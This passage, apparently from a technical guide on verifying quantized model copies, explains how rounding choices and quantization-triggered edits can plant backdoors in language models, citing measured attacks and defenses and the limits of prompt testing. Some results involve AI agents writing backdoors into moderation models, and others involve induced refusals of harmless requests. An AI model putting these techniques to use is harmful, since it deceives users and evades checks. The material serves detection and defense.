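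A failed test doesn't prove tampering, because the repackager may have used AWQ without mentioning it, or the checker may be using the wrong revision.

A user who needs more certainty can run the checker's own quantized version of the original release instead of the repackager's copy. The checker has usually already made this version for the comparison. It may not match the repackager's file, but the checker controls its inputs and build.

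## Changes hidden in rounding, and behavior that appears only after quantization

An attacker can use quantization to change how a model behaves. A dishonest repackager can take clean weights and choose which way each one rounds. A dishonest publisher can release a model that behaves well at 16 bits but misbehaves once someone else honestly quantizes it. An exact rebuild from the original release exposes the repackager's attack, but it can't detect the publisher's because it produces the same misbehaving model.

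### How small rounding choices add up

Rounding a weight to the nearest grid value changes it by at most half a step, while rounding it the other way changes it by between half a step and one step. Either error is small for a single weight, but a layer adds up thousands of weights multiplied by their inputs, so the error in its output depends on whether the individual errors cancel.

In the earlier example, the weights of the 4096 × 4096 matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a 4-bit step of 0.0054. If every input is 1 or −1, the output of one row is typically about 0.02 × √4096 = 1.28. The table shows how much rounding changes that output.

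| Rounding | Change for inputs the attacker chose | Typical change for other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, nearest value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 bits, always in the attacker's favor | 11 | 0.20 |
| 8 bits, always in the attacker's favor | 0.65 | 0.01 |

With nearest rounding, the errors vary in sign and mostly cancel. If the attacker instead always rounds in the direction that raises the output for one pattern of inputs, the average error is half a step, or 0.0027. For that pattern, all 4,096 errors add up to about 4096 × 0.0027 = 11. For other inputs, the errors still mostly cancel.

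An 8-bit grid has 255 steps where a 4-bit grid has 15, so each step is a seventeenth of the size and an attacker has much less room to alter weights through rounding. The example is extreme because real inputs rarely line up so neatly. An attacker who wants the model to keep working normally would also override only some of the rounding choices and let the effect build over several layers.

### Backdoors made by rounding alone

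Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack of this kind, called QURA, in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*. The attacker tampers with the rounding code in a quantization tool or service. The altered code can use the small, unlabeled calibration set the user supplies, but the attacker cannot influence the model's training.

The researchers attacked three image classifiers and BERT-base, a small model used to classify text. The trigger was a small patch in the image or the phrase "kidding me!" before the text. An attack succeeded if the model put an input containing the trigger into the class the attacker wanted. Each range below covers either three image datasets or six text datasets. Accuracy losses are relative to ordinary quantization at the same number of bits.

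| Model | 4-bit success | Largest 4-bit accuracy loss | 8-bit success | Largest 8-bit accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 78–96% | 1.9 points | 35–95% | 32.9 points |
| VGG-16 (images) | 90–100% | 0.9 points | 61–99% | 9.6 points |
| ViT-Tiny (images) | almost 100% | none | 98–100% | 0.5 points |
| BERT-base (text) | 85–100% | 1.3 points | 71–100% | 27.0 points |

At 4 bits, an accuracy test would rarely have detected the attack. The attacked ViT-Tiny was more accurate than its ordinary 4-bit version on all three datasets, probably because the attack also adjusts the rounding to preserve accuracy. At 8 bits, the attack had to override more rounding choices, and some of its successes were useless in practice. On ResNet-18, for example, it had a 95% success rate, but accuracy fell from 53% to 20%.

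Some of the text results are also weaker than they look. On one dataset, the model already assigned 49% of the inputs with the trigger phrase to the attacker's target class before the attack.

QURA's tests didn't include any large generative models. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method doesn't transfer directly to them, partly because their quantization tools don't calculate gradients, which show how each weight affects the result. The *LLMQuA* attack instead distorts the quantized weights directly to change how the model interprets particular words. It reduced the accuracy of content moderation by up to 67.91% on examples the models classified correctly before the attack, and it made models refuse over 90% of targeted requests. Performance on other tasks barely changed. A dishonest repackager can therefore put a backdoor into a large language model while quantizing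 it, but it's unclear whether rounding choices alone would be enough.

### Checks that expose a dishonest repackager

An exact rebuild exposes all of these changes if the checker's quantizer is clean. In the QURA scenario, the repackager may have unknowingly used altered software. A checker who installed the same software could reproduce the backdoor and report a match, so compiling the quantizer from llama.cpp's official source code is safer.

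If an exact rebuild isn't possible, the nearest-value test from the previous section will still catch k-quant weights that the attacker rounded the wrong way, but it won't catch changes made by altering the scales.

Detectors that examine only the suspect model are less reliable. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger, flagged seven of the nine image classifiers that Chen and colleagues had attacked with QURA at 4 bits, but none after they adapted the attack to avoid it.

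### Many originals can share one quantized form

Rounding discards information, so different original weights can get the same code. In the 4-bit example block from earlier, code 10 represents 0.018, and every weight between 0.014 and 0.022 rounds to it. That range contains 79 bf16 numbers. As long as the block's scale and minimum don't change, the publisher can replace the weight with any of the other 78 without changing the quantized file.

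Every weight has a range like this. If Q is the quantizer and the scales are fixed, the full-precision models W′ that produce the same file as W fill a box with one dimension per weight:

{W′ : Q(W′) = Q(W)} = [L₁, U₁] × [L₂, U₂] × … × [Lₙ, Uₙ]

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that full-precision models that round to the same quantized model can behave differently. If a weight affects the output, moving it within the range that rounds to the same value changes the full-precision model's behavior but leaves the quantized model unchanged.

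This alone proves only that some difference is possible. But as with rounding, small changes to billions of weights can add up to a large change in behavior. A dishonest publisher can therefore look for a well-behaved model that has the same quantized form as a harmful one, and release the well-behaved version.

### Attacks that researchers have measured

Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers. Egashira and colleagues extended them to language models in 2024, using the 8-bit LLM.int8() format and the 4-bit NF4 and FP4 formats. These formats are simple enough that the range for each weight can be calculated exactly. The k-quants seemed harder to attack because their scale search makes exact ranges impractical to calculate. In *Mind the Gap*, the same researchers found that estimated ranges were good enough for the attack to work.

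The researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B in nine k-quant types, from Q2_K to Q6_K. The largest rises in bad behavior after quantization were 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for unprompted mentions of McDonald's and 30.1 for refusals of harmless requests. All three figures come from versions of Llama-3.1-8B that they had prepared to misbehave in all nine types at once.

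| Behavior | Full precision | Q4_K_M | Smallest rise among nine types | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 63.9% | 55.6 points (Q4_K_S) | 88.7 points (Q3_K_S) |
| Mentions of McDonald's | 0.9% | 77.1% | 23.0 points (Q3_K_S) | 85.0 points (Q5_K_S) |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 1.6% | 23.4% | 19.5 points (Q3_K_S) | 30.1 points (Q3_K_L) |

Testing the full-precision model could even have encouraged someone to use it. A security scanner found a vulnerability rate of 0% in its code and 28.5% in the clean Llama model's, and the two models scored almost the same on a general knowledge test.

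Egashira and colleagues also attacked the safety training of four smaller models. At full precision, the models answered at most 15% of harmful requests, but their Q4_K_M versions answered between 75% and 94%.

The attack transferred only partly to GPTQ. The share of insecure code rose by 53.4 points in a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but mentions of McDonald's rose by less than one point.

Newer attacks are stronger or cover more uses:

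- Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, reported success rates of 86.00% for unnecessary refusals, 97.69% for answering harmful requests and 92.40% for inserting advertisements. Their attack targets the simpler formats.
- Dardini and colleagues prepared translation models that confused friendly and hostile forces in up to 85.02% of cases after quantization, and in none of the full-precision tests. The military messages were synthetic, which may have made the attack easier.
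- *Widening the Gap* introduces an attack aimed at the more sophisticated quantization methods that earlier attacks had failed to compromise.
- *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the threat to agents that use tools.

In a preliminary test, Liu and Tsai ran the *Mind the Gap* code on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and didn't get a working attack. This is weak evidence against the original result, since every model in *Mind the Gap* was at least twice as large. The format may also have mattered. Liu and Tsai used Qwen's 0.5B models elsewhere in their work, and the quantizer can't use k-quants for many of the matrices in those models.

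The attacks have good independent confirmation for the simpler formats. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) reproduced three published attacks on four language models while comparing defenses.

### Why comparing files does not expose a malicious original

A quantization made without tampering from a malicious original passes every comparison with that original, including an exact rebuild. Liu and Tsai point out that hardware attestation doesn't help either, because the enclave would correctly report that the quantization was done without tampering.

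If the publisher claims the checkpoint is an unmodified copy of Qwen's, comparing its tensors with Qwen's will show that it isn't. But if the publisher describes it as a new fine-tuned model, differences are expected, and there may be no clean version to compare it with.

Choosing another quantization format might disable the attack, but users can't count on it. Dardini and colleagues found that an attack's survival depended on the quantizer and the model's architecture, not just the number of bits. A publisher can also prepare one checkpoint so that the attack works in several formats, as the Llama results show. Testing for this kind of attack requires running the quantized model, because the full-precision version may show no sign of it.

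### Defenses that change the rounding

If the harmful behavior depends on a particular set of rounded weights, rounding some of them differently may remove it. The simplest defense is to add random noise to the original weights before quantizing them. Egashira and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 worked best for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama-3.1-8B needed only 0.0001, and its performance began to suffer at 0.001. The right amount therefore has to be found for each model, which is difficult without knowing what harmful behavior to test for.

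*Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more selective defense called EFRAP, which learns to round some weights away from the nearest value, targeting those that matter most for a backdoor and least for ordinary accuracy. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports eight tests of EFRAP on two image classifiers. In seven, it cut the attack's success rate from about 97% to at most 5.4%, but in the eighth the rate was still 47%.

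QuantGuard, a defense for language models from the June 2026 paper *Breaking the Rounding Trap*, uses harmless sample text to optimize the rounding. In tests by Seo and colleagues, attacks on undefended models had average success rates of 11% to 100% across 36 combinations of model, attack and behavior. QuantGuard reduced the rate to below 4% in 35 of them. In the remaining one, Gemma 2 2B still answered 63% of harmful requests.

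QuantGuard didn't help against the attack from *Widening the Gap*, which succeeded 69.42% of the time with the defense and 68.17% without it. That attack adds a few very large weights, which stretch the quantization grid so much that many other weights round to zero. Seo and colleagues suggest that QuantGuard fails because it can only choose among the values on the stretched grid.

Their own defense, ReQOR, leaves the quantized weights alone and adds a correction to each layer's output:

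corrected output = quantized output + P × (original output − quantized output)

Here P keeps only the directions in which the two outputs differ most on ordinary text. With 32 directions per matrix, ReQOR reduced the success rate of the *Widening the Gap* attack to 6.92%. Using every observed direction reduced it to 0.33% but took much more memory. In a separate comparison, the average size of the quantized models rose from 2.81 GiB to 2.90 GiB with 32 directions and to 4.90 GiB with all of them. The researchers tested only INT8, NF4 and FP4 models, and didn't try attacks designed to evade ReQOR.

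### The conflict with exact rebuilding

Liu and Tsai note that a repackager who uses EFRAP or QuantGuard produces a file that can't match an ordinary rebuild. The file will also contain weights that weren't rounded to the nearest code, which a checker would expect from an attack like QURA. The checker may not be able to tell from the weights alone whether the repackager was protecting users or attacking them.

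The repackager can reduce this problem by publishing the defense's code, settings and sample text, along with the random seed if the defense adds noise, so that checkers can repeat the process. Random noise is fairly easy to reproduce from a seed, but an optimization run may give different results on different hardware, as GPTQ does. Users who have the original release can also verify it, then apply the defense while quantizing it themselves.

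A separate correction like ReQOR's avoids the conflict because it leaves the quantized file unchanged, so a checker can still rebuild that file exactly. The checker can then calculate the correction from the original and quantized weights and compare it with the published one, allowing for small floating-point differences.

### When quantization weakens or removes an edit

Quantization can also undo changes that someone made openly and for good reasons, such as correcting a fact. Suppose an edit moves each of m weights by a small distance δ. A weight gets a new code only if it crosses a rounding boundary. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, the probability is δ/step, so the expected number of changed codes is

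m × δ / step

Each changed code moves its weight by a full step, so the total movement is on average the same as in the original edit, but the result is unpredictable when few weights change code. If an edit moves 4,096 weights by 1% of a step, about 41 of them will change code, give or take 6, and most of the edit's effect should survive. If it moves only 50 weights by that much, there is a 61% chance that none will change code and the edit will disappear completely.

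The same thing can happen with unlearning, training a model to forget particular information or skills. Developers try to keep the changes small to preserve the model's other abilities. If rounding removes enough of those changes, the quantized model can regain knowledge that the 16-bit version seemed to have lost. It would still be a faithful copy of the original release, and quantizing that release again in the same way would produce a match.

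Larger edits can survive quantization or make the model fragile. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested backdoors that AI agents had written directly into the weights of models that process images and text. The backdoor that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote into ShieldGemma 2, a content moderation model, worked every time at both 4 and 8 bits. Another, in PaliGemma, worked 96% of the time at 4 bits.

Quantization removed the backdoor from the other edited moderation models but also broke them. For example, a ShieldGemma version edited by Claude Mythos 5.2 classified every input as safe at 4 bits. The unedited models still worked at both precisions, so the edits must have made the weights more sensitive to rounding.

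Edits lost in rounding can also make it harder to identify a copy's source. If two revisions of a model differ by only a few tiny changes, they may produce identical quantized tensors. A matching rebuild then shows that the copy is a faithful quantization of the revision the checker used, but the repackager may have started from the other.

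## Measuring how closely two versions behave

A copy can give the same answers as its original even if its weights differ, and its answers can also change with the software that runs it. To measure how closely the two behave, a checker has to run both on the same inputs and decide beforehand how much difference to accept.

### Equivalence on a declared set of inputs

Two versions of a model are behaviorally equivalent if a chosen measure of difference stays within a stated tolerance on a stated set of inputs. For example, a checker might require a copy's accuracy on school math problems to be within two percentage points of the original's. Passing that test doesn't show that the copy translates as well as the original, or that its math accuracy is within one point.

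A checker can confirm that two versions match on every possible input only if the models are tiny. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) tested all 512 of the 3 × 3 matrices with two possible weight values, using all 125 possible inputs. Some matrices with different weights matched each other's predictions on every input. A language model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, can receive about 10^54 different ten-token prompts, so a checker has to test a sample of them.

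Eamaz and Soltanalian also point out that the weights alone don't determine what a model computes. The program running it may round the activations, which are intermediate results, and the key-value cache, which stores attention data about earlier tokens. A claim of equivalence therefore has to specify these rounding settings as well as the inputs.

### Perplexity, KL divergence, top-token agreement and churn

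Perplexity measures how well a single model predicts a text. If the model gives the text's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every token in the text a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two models directly. At each position in a text, both models assign a probability to every token that could come next. If P is the original's distribution and Q is the copy's, then

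KL = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Benchmarks usually give the average over many positions.

Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both versions assign the highest probability to the same token. Churn is the share of test items that one version answers correctly and the other answers incorrectly.

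The table works out the KL divergence at one position for a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Next token | Original | Copy | Original × ln(original / copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.108 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.081 |
| maybe | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.027 |

Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the copy gives them 0.60 and 0.30. Both models prefer "yes", and the KL divergence is 0.027. If the models give these probabilities at two positions, and the text contains "yes" at one and "no" at the other, the original's perplexity is 1/√(0.70 × 0.20) = 2.67 and the copy's is 1/√(0.60 × 0.30) = 2.36. The copy has the better perplexity even though its probabilities have moved away from the original's. A change in behavior can therefore leave perplexity unchanged, or lower it and look like an improvement.

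The most likely token can change even when the KL divergence is tiny. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39 and the copy swaps them, the divergence is only 0.001.

One different token can change the rest of an answer, so token-by-token comparisons give both models the same preceding text. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B wrote answers by always choosing its most likely token. At each position in those answers, a quantized version then chose the next token given the original's text up to that point. In one answer of 364 tokens, the two disagreed at 13 positions, an agreement of 96.4%. If the quantized version had written its own answer, it would have departed from the original's at the first of those positions.

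llama.cpp's `llama-perplexity` program calculates all of these measures except churn. A blog post by huy-rocks (2026) gives the commands. The checker first runs the original on a text and saves its probabilities with the option `--kl-divergence-base`, then runs the copy on the same text with `--kl-divergence` added. The usual text is WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) used 580 passages from it, which gave 147,900 positions to compare.

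### KL figures for common GGUF levels

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, measured the KL divergence of 41 GGUF files of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model from Mistral. They used the 16-bit original as the reference and WikiText as the text. The table shows their results for common levels. (ByteShape, the company the researchers work for, made some of the other files in the study.)

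| Level | Bits per weight | KL, Unsloth's file | KL, bartowski's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 0.0008 | – |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.69 | 0.0070 | 0.0071 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.86 | 0.0222 | 0.0219 |
| IQ4_XS | 4.33 | 0.0286 | 0.0284 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.89 | 0.0684 | – |
| Q2_K | 3.01 | 0.2936 | – |

The two repackagers' files diverge from the original by almost the same amount at every quantization level they share. If a third repackager's 4-bit Q4_K_M file of this model had a divergence of 0.07 in the same test, it would diverge as much from the original as a 3-bit file, and a checker should find out why.

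For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Nikolić and colleagues measured 0.0208 for bartowski's Q4_K_M file and 0.0140 for one from another repackager, AesSedai. AesSedai's file is slightly larger, at 5.11 bits per weight compared with 4.93. An unusual type map could explain the difference in their measurements.

The figures also depend heavily on the text. localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* used about 250,000 tokens of code, conversations, tool calls and other realistic inputs. The Q8_0 files from four uploaders gave identical results, but their divergence from the 16-bit version ranged from 0.069 on science questions to 0.466 on long documents. Even the lower figure is more than 80 times Devstral's at the same quantization level, although the model and the method of calculation also differ. A checker therefore can't apply a threshold from one benchmark to another.

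A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee good task scores. Nikolić and colleagues also tested their files on programming, math, tool use and other tasks. Across all 41 Devstral files, those with higher divergence tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.86 (−1 would mean a perfectly reversed ranking). Among the 16 files closest to the original, the correlation was only −0.24, which could easily be chance. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the correlation was −0.72 across all files and 0.00 among those closest to the original.

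Churn, the number of answers that changed between right and wrong, followed KL divergence more closely. Among the files closest to the original, its rank correlation with KL was 0.94 for the Qwen model and 0.55 for Devstral. A higher divergence therefore meant more of these changes, but not that the answers got worse overall.

*G²PTQ* (2026), a paper on a quantization method, takes a more favorable view of KL divergence as a guide to quality. It argues that KL is more dependable than task scores at 4 bits, where quality losses are often too small for the scores to show reliably. This dispute is about predicting quality, so a checker can use KL divergence to measure how far a copy has moved from its original whichever side is right.

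### Equal scores can hide different answers

Accuracy falls when a copy gets items wrong that the original got right, and rises when the reverse happens. If the two kinds of change are equally common, they cancel:

change in accuracy = (newly right − newly wrong) / items

churn = (newly right + newly wrong) / items

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline on the same test, for models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, while the median churn was 12.0%.

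In 145 of the comparisons, both versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, the quantized model got 34 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 34 right that the original had missed.

Newer quantized models change fewer answers. Most of the comparisons involve community quantizations of models from 2023, which had a median churn of 13.7%. The median was 4.8% for Red Hat and Neural Magic's more recent quantizations of Llama 3.1. The change in accuracy fell by about the same factor, so churn was still five times as large as the change in accuracy. These are results people chose to publish, so they may not represent quantized models in general.

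Two quantized versions can also disagree with each other. Singh made 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GPTQ and AWQ, using the same calibration text for both, and tested them on 1,000 school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Averaged over five random calibration samples, GPTQ scored 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%. But GPTQ alone was right on 9.12% of the problems and AWQ alone on 8.54%, for a churn of 17.66%. Nobody had tampered with either version, so high churn between a repackager's file and a checker's own quantization is weak evidence of tampering if the two used different methods.

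Singh chose this case because it was the clearest of eight cases. Its ratio of churn to accuracy difference was about 30, while the median across all eight was 12.7. In five of the eight, the choice of calibration sample affected which method scored higher.

### How many test items an equivalence claim needs

Finding no statistically significant difference between two models' accuracies isn't enough to call the models equivalent, though testers often do. A small test will find no significant difference between almost any two models. In 1,207 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the data could neither show a difference nor establish that the accuracies were within two points of each other.

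An equivalence test starts from a declared margin m. Give each item a value d of +1 if only the copy gets it right, −1 if only the original does, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is the difference in accuracy. Because d² is 1 whenever the outcomes differ and 0 when they agree, the average of d² is the churn c. If there is no true difference in accuracy, the variance of d is simply c, and the standard error of the measured difference over n items is

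√(c/n)

Under the usual method, TOST (two one-sided tests), two versions count as equivalent if the measured difference between them lies between −m and +m and is more than 1.645 standard errors from both limits, where m is the margin. A copy whose true difference from the original is as large as m has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Before running the test, the checker should work out how many items would give a faithful copy a good chance of passing. If the true difference is zero, the measured one will be within z standard errors of zero with a probability that depends on z. The test passes if m is at least (1.645 + z) standard errors, so

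n = c × ((1.645 + z) / m)²

Singh applied this formula to the comparison of GPTQ and AWQ, with a margin of two points and z = 0.842:

n = 0.1766 × ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.02)² ≈ 2,730

This number of items gives a 60% chance of passing, not the 80% Singh describes. A z of 0.842 gives an 80% chance of clearing one limit, but the measured difference has to clear both. An 80% chance of clearing both requires a z of 1.282, which raises the requirement to 3,781 items.

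The 1,000 items that Singh used were too few. The standard error was 1.33 points, and 1.645 times that is 2.19 points, so the test could not have passed even if the two methods had scored exactly the same.

The table shows how many items are needed for an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero.

| Churn | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,071 | 4,282 |
| 10% | 2,141 | 8,564 |
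| 17.66% | 3,781 | 15,124 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items the test needs. A real difference between the versions also raises that number, because it leaves less of the margin. If the true gap between GPTQ and AWQ were the measured 0.58 points, the test would need about 5,400 items.

In the formula, the number of items needed depends on churn, not directly on how hard the questions are. Quantization caused a median churn of 4.8% on GPQA and 14.0% on MMLU, although GPQA's graduate-level science questions are harder than MMLU's general knowledge questions. Establishing equivalence therefore takes nearly three times as many items on MMLU as on GPQA.

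A new version can pass an accuracy test even though some of its answers have changed, because gains and losses can cancel out, as in the geography example. A checker who cares about individual answers should also declare a limit on churn. If 50 of 1,000 answers change, for example, the churn is 5%, and the checker can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 6.1%.

Singh also audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, taken from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None came with a margin declared in advance or with item-by-item results for the tasks it covered, though three came with such results for other tasks. Without those results, nobody else can calculate the churn or repeat the paired test.

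Five of the claims gave too little information for Singh to assess. Of the other 11, 10 were based on enough items to support a margin of two points, even under the larger requirement above. The last, from the original GPTQ paper, was borderline because the paper didn't report its churn. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false.

### Faithful files that do not work

Patodiya's survey of Ollama's library included seven failing builds. She rebuilt five of them, and all five were faithful, yet none solved any of the 164 programming tasks.

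Running every task on all 305 builds would have taken a long time, so Patodiya began with a screen of 15 easy tasks. She chose them from 39 tasks that all 23 working versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had solved in an earlier study. She flagged a build as suspect if it solved at most two of the 15 while high-precision versions of the same model usually solved at least eight. All seven suspect builds then failed the full test. To check for failures the screen had missed, she ran more tasks on 66 builds that had passed, and all of them worked.

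All seven failures were in a small part of the library, the 48 builds that used 2- or 3-bit quantization on models with at most four billion parameters.

The table shows how much an importance matrix helped at the four failing levels of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with everything else unchanged. For comparison, Ollama's 4-bit build solved 132 tasks, and the 16-bit model had a perplexity of 11.5.

| Level | Tasks solved without a matrix | Tasks solved with one | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
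|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 | 66,391 | 14.4–14.9 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 | 920 | 214–217 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 | 333 | 71–73 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 | 373 | not reported |

The ranges come mainly from different calibration texts. With a matrix, the 2-bit version did better than any of the 3-bit versions, and Patodiya couldn't explain why. The missing matrix isn't a sufficient explanation, because the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B worked at all four levels without one, solving 13 to 15 of the 15 screening tasks.

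Some of the broken builds were hard to recognize from their style. When asked for a one-line function that returns the length of a string, the Q3_K_M build wrote a fluent introduction, a function header and a description, but no working code. Checking for repetition and for answers that ran to the length limit caught only four of the seven failures. Perplexity caught all five failures for which Patodiya measured it, at 27 to 5,700 times the 16-bit model's figure. But perplexity is an imprecise guide to how well a build works, since the Q3_K_M build made with a matrix had about six times the 16-bit model's perplexity and still solved at least 76 tasks.

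Ollama's 2-bit build differs so much from the 16-bit original that it looks sabotaged. But it shows no difference from an untampered quantization made the same way, and the two gave byte-identical answers to all 15 screening tasks. Users can decide whether to run the file by comparing it with the original, but to check whether the repackager changed it, they need the comparison with the untampered quantization.

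### Tests that need only sampled answers

Someone using a hosted model can usually see its answers but can't download the model file or see the full probabilities. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test that needs only the answers. The checker collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the service, using the same decoding settings, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

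The method compares how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, describes the version based on Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts have different characters or tokens. The test statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²):

MMD² = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

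Suppose a trusted model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the service's model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two answers have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The average similarity is 0.58 between two answers from the trusted model, 0.52 between two from the service's model and 0.54 between one from each, so MMD² is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

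*DiFR* also describes a test that gets more information from each answer by using the trusted model's probabilities. For each prompt, the checker takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the trusted model, then ranks them all by how likely the trusted model considers them. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. Over many prompts, a surplus of high or low ranks indicates a difference.

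Model developers also have an interest in such checks, because users may blame them for a provider's faulty deployment. Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Patodiya mentions, tests third-party deployments of the Kimi models.

Patodiya also cites a study that found output-based checks unreliable when a provider substitutes a quantized model or replaces the model for only some requests. Quantization is hard to detect because it changes the answers so little. Partial substitution makes the difference even smaller. If the service in the example sent only 10% of requests to the other model, it would answer "yes" 69% of the time, MMD² would fall from 0.02 to 0.0002, and the checker would need about 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

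A downloaded file can't switch to a different model between requests, and its user can compare probabilities directly, which is a much more sensitive test. But a file that behaves differently only when a rare trigger appears would still be hard to detect from a sample of ordinary prompts.

### Keeping the runtime out of the comparison

A difference in behavior may come from the software, settings or scoring instead of the file. In *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026), the same 16-bit model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, scored 55.7 on an instruction-following test when run from a GGUF file and 51.7 in Apple's MLX framework. The Q6_K version scored 60.7, five points above the 16-bit GGUF model it came from. The margin of error was about five points, so chance could explain both gaps. Someone comparing the GGUF copy of one model with the MLX version of another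 could easily attribute such a gap to the files.

The precision of the key-value cache can matter more than the quantization of the weights. localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache* ran the same 16-bit files with a 16-bit cache and with an 8-bit one. For Gemma 4, even the least affected category had a KL divergence of 0.214. Qwen 3.6 was much less sensitive, at no more than 0.142 in any category. huy-rocks used an 8-bit cache to fit a model on one graphics card, but used it for both the original and the quantized versions, which keeps the comparison fair.

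Scoring can have an even larger effect. The evaluation program that Singh used has two ways of finding the final number in a model's answer to a math problem. The strict one rejected answers with a dollar sign in front of the number. Scoring the same answers with the other method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 23.2% to 56.6%. In a smaller test, turning off the chat template changed the outcome on 32% of the math problems, compared with an average of 28.7% for quantizing the model.

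Calculating KL divergence can itself introduce errors. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), converting a model's fp16 scores to bf16 before the calculation changed the reported divergence of 8-bit versions by 31% to 124%. The checker should keep the scores in the precision the model produced them in.

To isolate the effect of the weights, the checker should give both versions the same tokens and run them in the same engine build, on the same hardware, with the same cache precision and context length. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* formats every file's prompts with the developer's official chat template, so a missing or altered template in a GGUF file can't affect the results. The checker has to compare the file's own template separately. For tasks that require written answers, always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness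 of sampling.

These controls do not remove the ordinary effects of quantization, which vary by model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares the developer's own GGUF files with the 16-bit originals. At Q4_K_M, the 32-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.1 points, and the 3.7-billion-parameter model lost 6.9. A seven-point loss therefore does not prove tampering in a small model, though it would be surprising in a large one.

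The checker can allow for this by making an honest quantization of the original and using it as a baseline:

1. Quantize the original release with the type map from the copy's header and the repackager's importance matrix, if it is available.
2. Run the original, the honest version and the copy on the same inputs with the same settings.
3. Compare both quantized versions with the original. Their KL divergence and churn should be similar.
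4. Compare the two quantized versions with each other as well, because two files can be equally far from the original and still behave differently.

If the importance matrix isn't available, the checker should quantize the original model several times with different calibration texts to see how much the results vary. In Singh's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the passages in the calibration text changed GPTQ's accuracy on the math problems by up to 4.8 points and AWQ's by up to 3.5. If the copy being checked falls within the range of the checker's own versions, it shows no sign of tampering on the inputs tested, but a result well outside that range needs an explanation.

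## What testing with prompts cannot rule out

A copy can match its original on every prompt a checker tries and still behave differently on others. A dishonest repackager can exploit this with trigger-conditioned behavior, which appears only when the input contains a particular feature, such as an unusual phrase.

### What a run of clean results proves

Suppose a checker draws N prompts at random from some source and sees no unwanted behavior on any of them. If the true rate of unwanted behavior on prompts from that source is p, the chance of N clean results is (1 − p)^N. That chance falls to 5% when

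p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

so the checker can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N. After 10,000 clean prompts, the limit is 0.03%. A user who then sends a million similar prompts could still get up to about 300 bad answers.

The limit applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who knows the trigger could put it in an email or a web page that the model will read.

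Random testing has almost no chance of finding even a short trigger if the whole trigger has to appear. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 different three-token sequences. If the 10,000 prompts are each 500 random tokens long, they contain about five million such sequences, so the chance that one of them is the trigger is about one in 200 million. For a 95% chance of including the trigger, the checker would need about six trillion prompts, which would take 190 years at a thousand per second. Using real text instead of random tokens may not help, because an attacker can choose tokens that rarely occur together.

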